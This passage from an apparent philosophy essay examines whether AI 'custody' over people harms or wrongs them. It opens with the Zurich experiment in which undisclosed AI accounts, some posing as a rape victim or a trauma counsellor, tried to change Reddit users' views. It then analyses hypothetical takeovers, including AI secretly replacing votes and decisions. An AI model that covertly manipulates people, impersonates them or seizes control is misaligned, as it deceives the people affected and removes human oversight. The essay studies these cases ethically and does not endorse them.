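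In a covert experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The people on the forum didn't know they were dealing with AI. If a reply changes someone's mind, they award it a "delta". According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. After they excluded posts that were later deleted, 478 remained.

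When the AI was given only the post, 17 per cent of its comments earned a delta, compared with 18 per cent when it was also given guesses about the poster's age, sex, politics and other characteristics, and 9 per cent when researchers trained it to imitate the forum's successful comments. Ordinary human comments earned one 3 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the AI, because the human figure includes anyone who chose to reply, while the researchers' system picked each AI comment from 16 drafts. *Can AI Change Your View?* also reports that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Some may have suspected this without saying so, but if many did, it is surprising that none mentioned it.

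The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but said that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. The moderators complained that the researchers had manipulated people without asking. Both could be right, because the university was talking about harm and the moderators were complaining about a wrong. A user who enjoyed the argument and learned from it might have suffered no harm and still have been entitled to know that he was arguing with an AI.

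Some commenters on Retraction Watch's article disagreed about this. One asked why it mattered whether AI had written the words if they had an effect anyway. Another answered that he needed to know whom he was talking to in order to judge what he was reading. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, said they regretted any discomfort the study had caused. The discomfort began when people found out, months after the researchers had broken the rules.

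This wasn't custody either, because the AI could only offer arguments, on a forum where people had asked for them, and Reddit suspended the accounts once the experiment became known. But the experiment does show that people can fail to notice an AI's influence on their opinions, which is one of the things a hidden custodian would rely on.

### Four kinds of custody

Custody could take several forms, and the accounts of harm and wrong apply to them differently. In each of the four cases below, people's lives are exactly as pleasant as they would have been if people had kept control. An AI system may not be able to have duties, in which case only its builders can have wronged anyone. The last column assumes that either the AI or its builders owed people a duty not to take decisions from them without asking.

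| | Harmed, if only pleasure and pain count? | Harmed, on Feinberg's account? | Harmed, if control is good in itself? | Wronged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden takeover | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informed handover | No | Those who still want control | Yes, in one respect | Those who didn't agree |
| Born into custody | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if they never get a choice |
| A custodian who never interferes | No | Only those who want to be at nobody's mercy | Probably not | Disputed |

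In the hidden takeover, AI systems secretly replace people's votes and business decisions with their own, so everyone is in Ben's position. People wanted to run their own affairs, and the custodian has thwarted that interest while producing the results itself, much as Nozick's result machine does. It has wronged them because it did this without asking them. They are worse off than Ben in one way, since no honest postman is left to tell them the truth.

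In the informed handover, adults who understand what they are doing vote to give an AI final control permanently. Those who voted for it and no longer want control have lost nothing they had a stake in, and their consent removes their complaint. If control is good in itself, they have still given up something good for them, though they may have gained more than they lost. Those who voted against it are in a worse position. Unlike the losers of an ordinary election, they can't try again in five years, so they may also have a complaint against the neighbours who outvoted them.

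People born into custody are like Clara. On Feinberg's account, it is hard to identify an interest that the custodian has set back, because they never wanted control. If control is good in itself, the custodian harms them by keeping it from them when they could have learned to use it. They can complain about how the custodian has treated them since they were born, even though they can't complain that it brought them into existence. Their grandparents' vote doesn't settle whether they have been wronged, because nobody can waive a complaint for people who don't yet exist. Giving them a real chance to choose would answer most of the complaint, as it would for Clara.

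The last custodian could overrule any human decision but never does. People govern themselves, and even their foolish decisions take effect. If control means making choices that take effect, they have it, so it is hard to say what they have lost. On Feinberg's account, the arrangement could harm only people with a stable desire to be at nobody's mercy. Sparrow would say that everyone under the custodian is unfree, but he would need a further premise to show that this makes their lives worse.

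Whether this custodian wrongs anyone may depend on how it got its power. If a stranger secretly copied your front-door key and kept it for forty years without using it, you could still complain about the copying, but a locksmith doesn't wrong you just by being able to open your door. An AI that had quietly taken control of the power stations would be like the stranger, while one that was just much cleverer than everyone else would be more like the locksmith. It also matters why the AI has never interfered. If the only reason is that nobody has tried to switch it off, its record is no evidence that it would allow this.
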